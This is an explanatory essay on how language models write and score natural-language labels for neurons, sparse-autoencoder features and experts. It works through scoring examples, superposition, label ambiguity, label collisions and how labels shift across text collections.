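# Why natural-language labels for parts of a neural network can mislead

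## What a label is and how it is made

A natural-language label is a short description, such as "plural nouns" or "closes LaTeX brackets", of what one part of a neural network responds to or does. Researchers use labels in interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained networks work inside. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but nobody decides beforehand what each part will do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. A large language model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so since 2023 researchers have increasingly used other language models to write the labels. People use the labels to search a model for a concept or to pick a part to edit, and some hope the labels will help them catch safety problems before a model is released.

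### The parts that get labels

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward sublayer works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer adds to the same sum, no single part determines the prediction, and one part's contribution may reinforce or cancel another's.

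A component is any part of a network that gets a label. The smallest is the neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, which is the list of numbers the layer computes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron in a scene-classifying image network that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby. Many neurons, though, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, so a single coordinate takes part in many of them.

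Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to get around this. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of coefficients z, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Each direction, together with its coefficient on each token, is called a feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, with fewer than 60 typically active at once. One of their example features is labeled "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". Training rewards an SAE for accurate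 reconstruction and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), stresses that whether a feature matches a human concept is a separate question.

Experts are the largest components that get labels. Some transformers replace the feed-forward sublayer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of parallel sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of g·E(x) over all experts, where E(x) is an expert's output for the input x and g is the router's weight for that expert, which is zero if the router doesn't pick it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) labels an expert in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B "Closing LaTeX environments". That expert is active inside LaTeX formatting blocks and promotes closing brackets. Because an expert has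 many neurons and no single activation value, Herbst and colleagues measure its activity by the length of its output vector times the router's weight, which is the size of the change it makes to the residual stream.

### From a text collection to a sentence

Labels for all of these are made in much the same way. Researchers first run a large collection of text through the model and record how active each component is on every token. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens from a public collection of training text, in stretches of 256. Even that gave few examples of rare features. In the 131,000-feature dictionary, about 30 per cent of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent never fired, so there were no examples from which to label them.

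The next step is to choose passages, usually the top-activating examples, which are the passages on which the component is most active. Herbst and colleagues take the top 20 for each expert. A language model, the explainer, then reads the passages and writes the label. In the version of Paulo and colleagues, it receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between delimiters and their strengths listed afterwards, and an instruction to describe concisely what the passages have in common. One demonstration in their prompt has passages containing "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the example answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The explainer usually receives no other information about the component. Herbst and colleagues also give it the three tokens that the expert promotes most when it is most active, as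 a hint about the expert's effects.

The choice of passages can change the label a good deal. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, when the explainer was given only top-activating examples. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its accuracy at telling active from inactive passages rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, but the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. On average the wider sample did better in their tests, but no single way of choosing passages was best for every feature.

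In the last step, a second model, the scorer, receives the label and passages that the explainer has not seen. It uses the label to predict where the component is active in those passages, and the label's score is how well these predictions match the component's actual activity.

### How the method developed

Automatic labelling began with images and a fixed list of words. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled pictures with labels for more than a thousand visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers, but those for scenes and textures apply to the whole picture. For each unit of an image network, they kept the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area these regions shared with each concept's regions by the total area the two covered. The unit got the best-matching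 concept as its label if this ratio passed 0.04, a low threshold. They noted that a unit tuned to a concept missing from the pictures would score badly. *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), extended the point to every method that uses a data set to interpret neurons, since all of them depend on how varied the examples are.

MILAN, the procedure in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with open-ended phrases. It represented a neuron by the 15 images that activated it most and searched for a phrase that was likely given those images but unlikely as a description of neurons in general. The second condition kept the search from returning a phrase that would fit any neuron.

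Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) took the step to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write and then score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI, where they did the work, reported in a post of the same title that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could do very badly on a different kind of text. Researchers soon applied the same method to SAE features, whose labels scored higher than those of neurons in tests by Paulo and colleagues.

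The routine is largely the same in 2026. Much of the work uses delphi, the code library that Paulo and colleagues released, and Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and activating passages. *DECODE* (2026) takes 20 activating passages per feature from Neuronpedia and scores three independently written labels for each feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a stricter protocol. It uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and mixes up to ten top-activating passages with five from each quarter of the activation range. Two open models then write one-sentence labels and test each other's. Other papers change how the label is produced. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains small adapters to produce labels, though it still uses delphi to score them, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025)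 writes labels in a structured language instead of free-form sentences.

### Three scores, worked by hand

Simulation is the oldest of the standard tests. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a, over all tokens of all test passages together:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(p − mean p)²]

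A score of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

For the detection score, the scorer reads a whole passage and answers whether the component is active anywhere in it. For the fuzzing score, it sees passages with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both scores are usually given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, whatever the mix of active and inactive passages.

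Suppose a feature fires at strength 8 on the name of a weekday, but only directly after the word "on". The explainer has labeled it "days of the week". There are four test passages, each with four one-token words.

| Passage | Real activation | Simulation | Detection answer | Fuzzing: marked word, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We meet on Monday | 8 on "Monday" | 10 on "Monday" | active (right) | "Monday", fits (right) |
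| She left on Friday | 8 on "Friday" | 10 on "Friday" | active (right) | "Friday", fits (right) |
| Monday was very cold | none | 10 on "Monday" | active (wrong) | "cold", does not fit (right) |
| The soup needs salt | none | none | inactive (right) | "soup", does not fit (right) |

In detection, the scorer accepts both active passages and rejects one of the two inactive ones, so the score is ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. The fuzzing score is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, because the mark in the third passage happened to fall on "cold". For simulation, the 16 real activations have a mean of 1 and the 16 predictions have a mean of 1.875. The numerator of the correlation is 130 and the denominator is √(112 × 243.75), or about 165.2, so the score is 0.79. Predicting 10 where the truth was 8 does not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. Replacing the cold Monday passage with a sentence that names no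 weekday would raise the detection and simulation scores to 1 as well, but the label would be just as wrong.

The scores for real labels can differ much more. Paulo and colleagues describe a label about web addresses containing query parameters that scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked text that was not a link, whereas in simulation it had to identify which pieces of the address the feature fired on. Simulation also costs the most. Scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost an estimated $3,600 by simulation at its cheapest, compared with $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). However, Chen (2026) has since shown in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading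 Them* that rules which ignore the label can do well on some fuzzing items.

Papers can use the same name for scores they calculate differently, so a 0.8 in one paper is not always comparable with a 0.8 in another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes detection and fuzzing scores as the area under a curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a positive example above a negative one. Herbst and colleagues use F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of active passages found. The benchmark SAEBench, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, uses accuracy over 14 short windows of text per feature.

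### Four claims in one label

A reader who sees a feature labeled "days of the week" can safely conclude that weekday names were common in the passages the explainer was given. Each further conclusion needs its own test, though it is easy to draw one without testing it.

A reader may think that the component fires on all text that names weekdays. To test this, a researcher starts from the label, collects or writes passages that name weekdays in as many settings as possible, and checks whether the component is active in each. The invented feature fails this test because it is inactive on "Monday was very cold".

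To test the claim that a component fires only on text that fits its label, one takes passages from the whole range of the component's activity, weak as well as strong, and checks whether the label fits them. A component can easily pass this test without firing on all the text that fits the label, or the reverse. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, because the feature does not fire on other uses of the word, while "stop after don't" is too narrow, because the feature also fires after "won't". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) requires a label to meet both conditions, so the neuron must activate on "all and only" the strings that refer to the concept.

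The inactive passages mostly determine how convincing such a test is. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it rests on selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen passages, both active and inactive. For stronger evidence they want counterexamples and hard negatives, which are inactive passages that seem to fit the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its harder cases from passages where the feature under test is inactive and a feature with a similar direction is active.

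Many readers will also assume that the component causes related output, for example that the weekday feature makes the model write about weekdays. The three scores don't test this, because they only compare a label with activations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either role. Paulo and colleagues found a reverse case, a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write words related to reputation, though no simple description covers the text that activates it. To test a causal claim, researchers have to change the component and see how the model's output changes. They can remove the component's output or replace it with a fixed value (ablation), or raise or lower its activation (steering).

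Finally, calling a component "the weekday feature" implies that no other component does the same job. Ablating that component alone cannot show whether this is true. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the component, or another may have compensated for its loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model with redundant pathways can lose a feature it really uses without visible effect. If the output changes, other components may still contribute just as much. Testing the claim requires intervening on several components, separately and together. Räuker and colleagues observed in 2022 that the effect of disturbing a neuron can vary with the context and with which other neurons are disturbed.

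Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts and judge most of their labels to be good, but they warn against trusting the labels too far. They write that a short description can hide prompt dependence, dataset artifacts and interactions between experts. Prompt dependence means that a component's response or effect changes with the surrounding text in ways the label does not describe. A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how someone chose or built a set of texts and that would not hold on other texts. An interaction means that a component's effect on the output depends on what other components are doing. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as "tentative summaries" and checking them by running ablations and by testing them on text unlike the text they came from.

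## Arguments about what a short description can settle

A reader can work out part of what a label leaves out without running another experiment on the model. For example, because of superposition, a neuron could respond to several concepts even though its top-activating examples all show the same one.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on made-up data to find out whether a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Each input x was a list of numbers, one per concept, giving how strongly that concept was present. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild it as x′:

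h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one concept, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When h had only two numbers and five concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five concepts were equally important and each was present 5 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

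Suppose the five concepts are tennis, weddings, tax, volcanoes and bread, each direction has length 1, and the tennis direction lies along neuron 1. A concept at full strength sets neuron 1 to the cosine of its angle from the tennis direction and neuron 2 to the sine of that angle.

| Concept | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weddings | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
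| Tax | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Volcanoes | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Bread | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network can still distinguish the concepts because it uses both neurons. For a passage about weddings, h is (0.31, 0.95), which matches the wedding direction better than any other. This method fails when two concepts appear together. A passage about the bread at a wedding gives (0.62, 0), the same as a moderately strong mention of tennis. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it does little harm to the network's performance as long as concepts rarely appear together.

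Someone who labels neuron 1 sees only the first column of numbers. Suppose each passage contains one of tennis, weddings or bread, all three are equally common, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every passage on which neuron 1 exceeds 0.31 is then about tennis. Those passages make up 23 per cent of the passages that activate the neuron, so an explainer could read thousands of top-activating examples and find nothing but tennis. Below 0.31, 87 per cent of the active passages are about weddings or bread. The label "tennis" would get a detection score of 1 if the active test passages came from the top of the range, and 0.67 if they came from the whole range.

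The exact numbers depend on having placed tennis on neuron 1. In the pentagon network, h has no activation function of its own, so rotating all five directions together doesn't change the network's output. After a turn of 18 degrees, neuron 1 would respond at 0.95 to tennis, at 0.59 to bread and not at all to weddings. A second experiment by Elhage and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, with a ReLU on the neurons, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons. When the inputs were rare enough, many neurons had one "primary" concept with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Such a neuron's largest activations come almost entirely from its primary concept, while its smaller ones come from a mix of concepts. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already described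 neurons in real language models in a similar way.

Some of the toy networks used small activations that could be mistaken for noise. In an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition, a neuron might take in one concept with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, while its output weights for the two are ½ and 2. The neuron reacts four times as strongly to the first concept, and the network then amplifies the second four times as much on the way out. A second neuron cancels most of the resulting interference. A label that covers only the first neuron's strong activations would miss its role in processing the second concept.

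It is uncertain how much of this happens in large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It notes that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and that methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Interference is still a practical worry for people who build these tools. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider it a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to giving general descriptions of the model, such as labels.

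The argument is strongest for neurons. If an SAE found the five directions in the example, it would have one feature for each concept, and "tennis" would be a correct label for the first. The argument's strength for SAE features therefore depends on how closely the learned dictionary matches the directions the model uses, and nobody has a list of those directions to compare it with.

### Words that leave the claim open

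It is often unclear what a natural-language label claims, even when the component it describes responds to a single concept. The "all and only" test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a label as standing for a set of strings, so anyone who applies the test must first decide which strings belong to the set. For example, GPT-4 labelled a neuron in GPT-2 XL "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean that the neuron fires on all sentence-ending punctuation and most often on periods, or that it fires only on periods.

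The choice of reading can decide whether the label passes. Suppose the neuron fires on full stops alone, and a tester tries five sentences that end in a full stop and five that end in a question mark. The label is right about all ten sentences on the narrow reading but wrong about five on the broad one. Other labels in the set also give a general concept followed by a narrower one, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Two people who disagree about such a phrase can ask each other what they meant, but the usual labelling routine has no step for asking the explainer.

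More than 30 per cent of the OpenAI labels, covering over 90,000 neurons, contain the phrase "related to", which can leave a label's scope unclear. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Labels that look precise can also be ambiguous. The researchers remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations" because they had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" included 2000 and 2003 before they could test that label.

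Labels for SAE features can be just as unclear about their scope. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates labels from a feature's direction instead of from example passages, describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In the top-activating examples, the token with the highest activation is always "forever", and SAEVerbalizer's label is "forever". A reader of the Neuronpedia label would expect the feature to fire on "eternal" too. The top examples don't support that, but they can't rule out a weaker response to "eternal".

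Labels in a formal language would remove some of this ambiguity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers a restricted form of English with fixed rules, but points out that readers would need training to understand it. It may then be better to use an existing formalism, such as a programming language. But formal labels would lose the main attraction of natural-language ones, which is that anyone who reads English can use them straight away.

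*Semantic Regexes* gives some idea of how serious that drawback is. Its labels are built from three kinds of pattern. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches the forms of one word ("color", "colors", "coloring"), and a *field* matches a category of meaning, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". Labels can also put patterns in sequence or restrict them to a context, for example to match colour words only in political text. Someone writing the full-stop label in this language would have to choose between the symbol "." and a field for sentence-ending punctuation, so the reader would know which one was meant.

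The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, although only one of the measures passed the statistical test for "no worse" on all three sets of features, and detection passed on just one set. The structured labels were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels made by a version of Paulo and colleagues' method. In a study with 24 AI experts, each participant read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Participants did as well or better with the structured label on 9 of 12 features, after only a short description of the language and one example. For a feature that fires on clock times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the structured label included "p.m.", while one reader of the English label took it to mean any time in the evening. So people seem to need little training to use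 the structured labels, at least if they already work with AI.

In one case, the study also found that the extra words of English helped. One feature fired on days of the week inside full sentences. Given the field "days of the week", many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led participants to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

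However, a formal syntax doesn't make the words inside it precise. The field "musician" describes a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, and a reader would wrongly expect it to fire on "guitarist". Replacing the field with a list of names would remove the ambiguity but make the label tediously long. The syntax also doesn't help much with polysemantic components. *Semantic Regexes* reports that heavily mixed features get long strings of unrelated alternatives as labels. Such a label at least shows that the component has no simple description, which a fluent English sentence can hide.

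### One label on many features

A label can be true and precise and still fail to pick out one component. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, a preprint by an independent researcher, calls this descriptive collision. The collision cluster of a feature is the set of all features that have the same label, including the feature itself. McCann measures the overall effect by the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much a label narrows down the choice of feature:

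I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features, and nₐ is the number of features with label a. The first term is the number of bits needed to single out one of the N features. The sum is the average number of bits still needed once the label is known. For example, in a set of eight features, four might be labeled "plural nouns", two might be labeled "dates", and the other two might each have a unique label. Singling out one of the eight takes 3 bits. Once the label is known, an average of 4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 bits are still needed, so the labels supply 1.75 of the 3 bits.

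McCann applied the formula to 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. A human expert had labelled them for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study of how features work together in a model. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features, spread over 18 locations in the two models. The labels provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to single out a feature. The missing 2.85 bits leave as much uncertainty as a blind choice among about seven features. McCann gives an average of 3.07 features per label, but the average feature is in a group of more than 20 with the same label, because so many of the features are in the largest groups.

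These figures probably overstate how often labels would collide in a random sample of features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* looked for features involved in particular tasks, one of which was making verbs agree with their subjects, so it unsurprisingly found many features for plural nouns. McCann partly concedes the point, attributing the heavier overlap in Gemma to its many features from the same conceptual region. The preprint also lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia with one duplicate, which would leave 746 features, not 722, and this small difference is unexplained.

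Counting identical strings treats "plural nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects" as three unrelated labels, which hides some of the overlap. It also leaves out the notes the expert attached to 70 of the features. Some of the "plural nouns" features have notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", so the expert sometimes knew of a difference that isn't in the label.

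McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones, but did not test this. McCann's measure, a count of identical strings, would be a poor test because it misses paraphrases. When *Semantic Regexes* labelled the same features several times from different samples of passages, the long English labels never came out the same twice. Such labels would hardly ever count as collisions, even if dozens of them were paraphrases of "plural nouns". Grouping labels by meaning gives a better idea of the overlap. In the OpenAI set, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 labels, or 27 per cent. About 13 per cent of all the labels were about numbers.

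### A score that compares neighbours

Detection scores may not reveal a collision, because they compare a label with the activity of only one feature. Suppose one feature fires on passages about chess openings and another on passages about chess endgames, and both are labelled "chess". If the inactive test passages are random web text, few of them mention chess. The scorer then accepts nearly all the active passages and rejects nearly all the inactive ones, so both features score close to 1.

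McCann's proposition is that two features with the same label must get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. This is true but covers only an extreme case, and it makes detection seem worse at telling features apart than it is. Plural nouns are so common that a random inactive passage usually contains some. The label "plural nouns" would therefore lose points on a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra, because the scorer would accept many passages where the feature is inactive. Detection fails to distinguish features that share a concept mainly when that concept is rare in the inactive passages.

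The remedy that McCann proposes, discrimination scoring, puts the neighbouring features into the test:

1. Record on which texts in a reference collection each feature is active.
2. For the feature under test, find the k features that overlap with it most. Overlap is the number of texts on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. In every pair, one text activates only the feature under test and the other activates only the neighbour.
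4. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
5. Count how often the text that activates the feature under test gets the higher probability, and average this share over the neighbours.

The label "chess" gives the model no basis for choosing between a text about openings and one about endgames, so the score is about 0.5. The label "chess openings" would bring it close to 1. McCann suggests using four pairs for each of eight neighbours, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That estimate seems to treat a detection score as a single judgement. The 32 pairs require 64 judgements, while Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature when they compared ways of writing labels.

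McCann did not run the test with a language model, so the preprint does not show how real labels would do. The result would also depend on how one picks the neighbours. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to draw, so the new score is undefined in the one case the proposition covers. Even so, the idea is sound, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* already uses similar features to find its harder test cases.

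McCann's alternative of dividing the detection score by the size of the collision cluster takes less work but is harder to defend. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to about 0.009, however well the label described the feature. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by rewording the label slightly each time.

### When a shared label is good enough

One can object that a label doesn't need to be unique. A feature's layer and index number already identify it exactly. The label is there to describe what kind of feature it is, so several features can share one, just as many library books share the subject heading "chess".

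*Sparse Feature Circuits* gives a good example of labels working this way. In SHIFT, its method for editing a classifier, a person looks through the features the classifier relies on and removes those that should be irrelevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a model that guesses someone's profession from a text may rely on their gender, so the editor removes features such as detectors of feminine pronouns. SHIFT worked significantly better than a similar method that removed neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage. Ten of the features in McCann's count are labelled "she", and someone who wants to take gender out of a classifier can remove all ten without telling them apart.

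Shared labels can be informative. *Semantic Regexes* gives an example of two features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B that both fire on the word "Advertisement". Their English labels differ, but their structured labels are identical, which makes it easy to see that the features may be duplicates. Explaining a behaviour often involves finding such duplicates, and a false distinction between their labels would make them harder to find. McCann accepts that some shared labels are harmless for this reason and leaves separating them from the harmful ones to later work.

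The objection is correct that low mutual information is not a defect in itself. But it doesn't help someone who uses the label as a name and writes that "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb", when the label could refer to any of 101 features. People who use labels to remove a whole category of features need to know whether the labels have led them to every member. If they were removing gender features, they would miss one that responds to gender but has a label about family relationships.

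Researchers can't determine by argument how often this matters in trained models. Neuron 1 in the pentagon and a neuron that responds only to tennis have the same top-activating examples, so they would get the same label, which would be right only for the second neuron. To find out which kind is more common, researchers have to look at weaker activations and at text from outside the collection used to produce the label.

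## The same component read on different text collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind, before the automatic labelling of language models, on BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. In a pilot with one text collection, many of BERT's neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried another collection. Much of the present concern about dataset artifacts grew out of this result.

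### One neuron, four collections

The main experiment used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's vector in the final layer as a summary of the sentence. The neurons in the study are this vector's 768 coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

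On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could label the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

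To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences, two annotators per set, and noted any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets held the top examples of a randomly chosen neuron, some held the top examples of a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with no expected meaning), and the rest held sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection each set came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

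| Content of the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample is small and may be smaller than it looks. The paper reports 25 neurons, but that is also the total of its counts for the separate collections, so the 80 per cent figure seems to be based on 25 sets of ten sentences.

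Random directions showed just as many patterns in their top examples as neurons did. If such patterns were good evidence that BERT uses a neuron to represent something, random directions should show far fewer. So even when two readers agree on a clear pattern in a component's top examples, they have learned little about whether the component is a meaningful unit of the model.

It is less clear how far this applies to other components. No activation function acts separately on each coordinate of BERT's final vector, so there is less reason to expect a coordinate to represent a single concept than to expect it of a neuron in a feed-forward sublayer. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at two earlier layers only informally. They left to later work the vectors for individual tokens, which most labelling now uses.

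### How one direction gets several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes: each collection covers only a narrow slice of the language, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there. To see how the first two work together, suppose BERT's vectors had only two coordinates, one for each neuron, and the sentences formed four tight clusters, two in a collection of questions and two in an encyclopedia. The last column gives each cluster's value along the direction halfway between the two neurons, calculated by adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2.

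| Cluster | Collection | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | Questions | 4 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Questions about recipes | Questions | 1 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Dated events | Encyclopedia | 4 | −6 | −1.4 |
| Village populations | Encyclopedia | 1 | −10 | −6.4 |

Someone labeling neuron 1 will write "songs" if they use the questions and "dated events" if they use the encyclopedia. The halfway direction would get the label "recipes" from the questions and "dated events" from the encyclopedia. Every direction has some cluster of similar sentences at its far end, so even a random direction will have top examples with a clear pattern.

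BERT's real vectors met both conditions to some extent. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupy different regions. The evidence for the role of clusters is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely a direction's top sentences resembled a group of nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 where annotators found a pattern and 0.010 where they did not. Both values are very low, and the difference was statistically significant overall but not within either of the Wikipedia collections.

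Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest supplied 48 per cent of all top examples in that collection, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10 per cent. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Language-model explainers may make the same error, since they are usually asked to describe what the passages have in common, even if the passages have nothing in common.

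Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can be present in such a space:

- A *global concept* becomes more common along a direction from any starting point. Music would be a global concept for neuron 1 if higher values went with more sentences about music in both collections.
- A *dataset-level concept* does this only in the region that one collection occupies. In the example, higher values of neuron 1 bring more music among the questions but none in the encyclopedia.
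- A *local concept* is a cluster without a direction. If there were a cluster of questions about weddings at 2.5 on neuron 1, weddings would become more common and then less common as the value rose.

We can't distinguish between these from top examples, which come only from the far end of the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore divided each neuron's range into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than expected by chance, so BERT seems to have some global directions. But fewer than one in ten of the trends in any one collection held in all four, and the tokens that most often had such trends were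 quotation marks and words like "can" and "is", rather than words about topics like songs or wars.

### The same test with pictures

Labels in image networks also depend on the collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal, to label neurons in a network that classifies scenes. Their method, Network Dissection, matches a neuron's most active image regions with a fixed list of concepts. Of the 123 neurons that got a label from both collections, about half got very different ones. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 changed from "washer" to "bicycle". The paper gives the number of neurons with very different labels as 60 in one place and 69 in another, and the longer list includes pairs as close as "sea" and "boat", so the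 exact share depends on what counts as very different.

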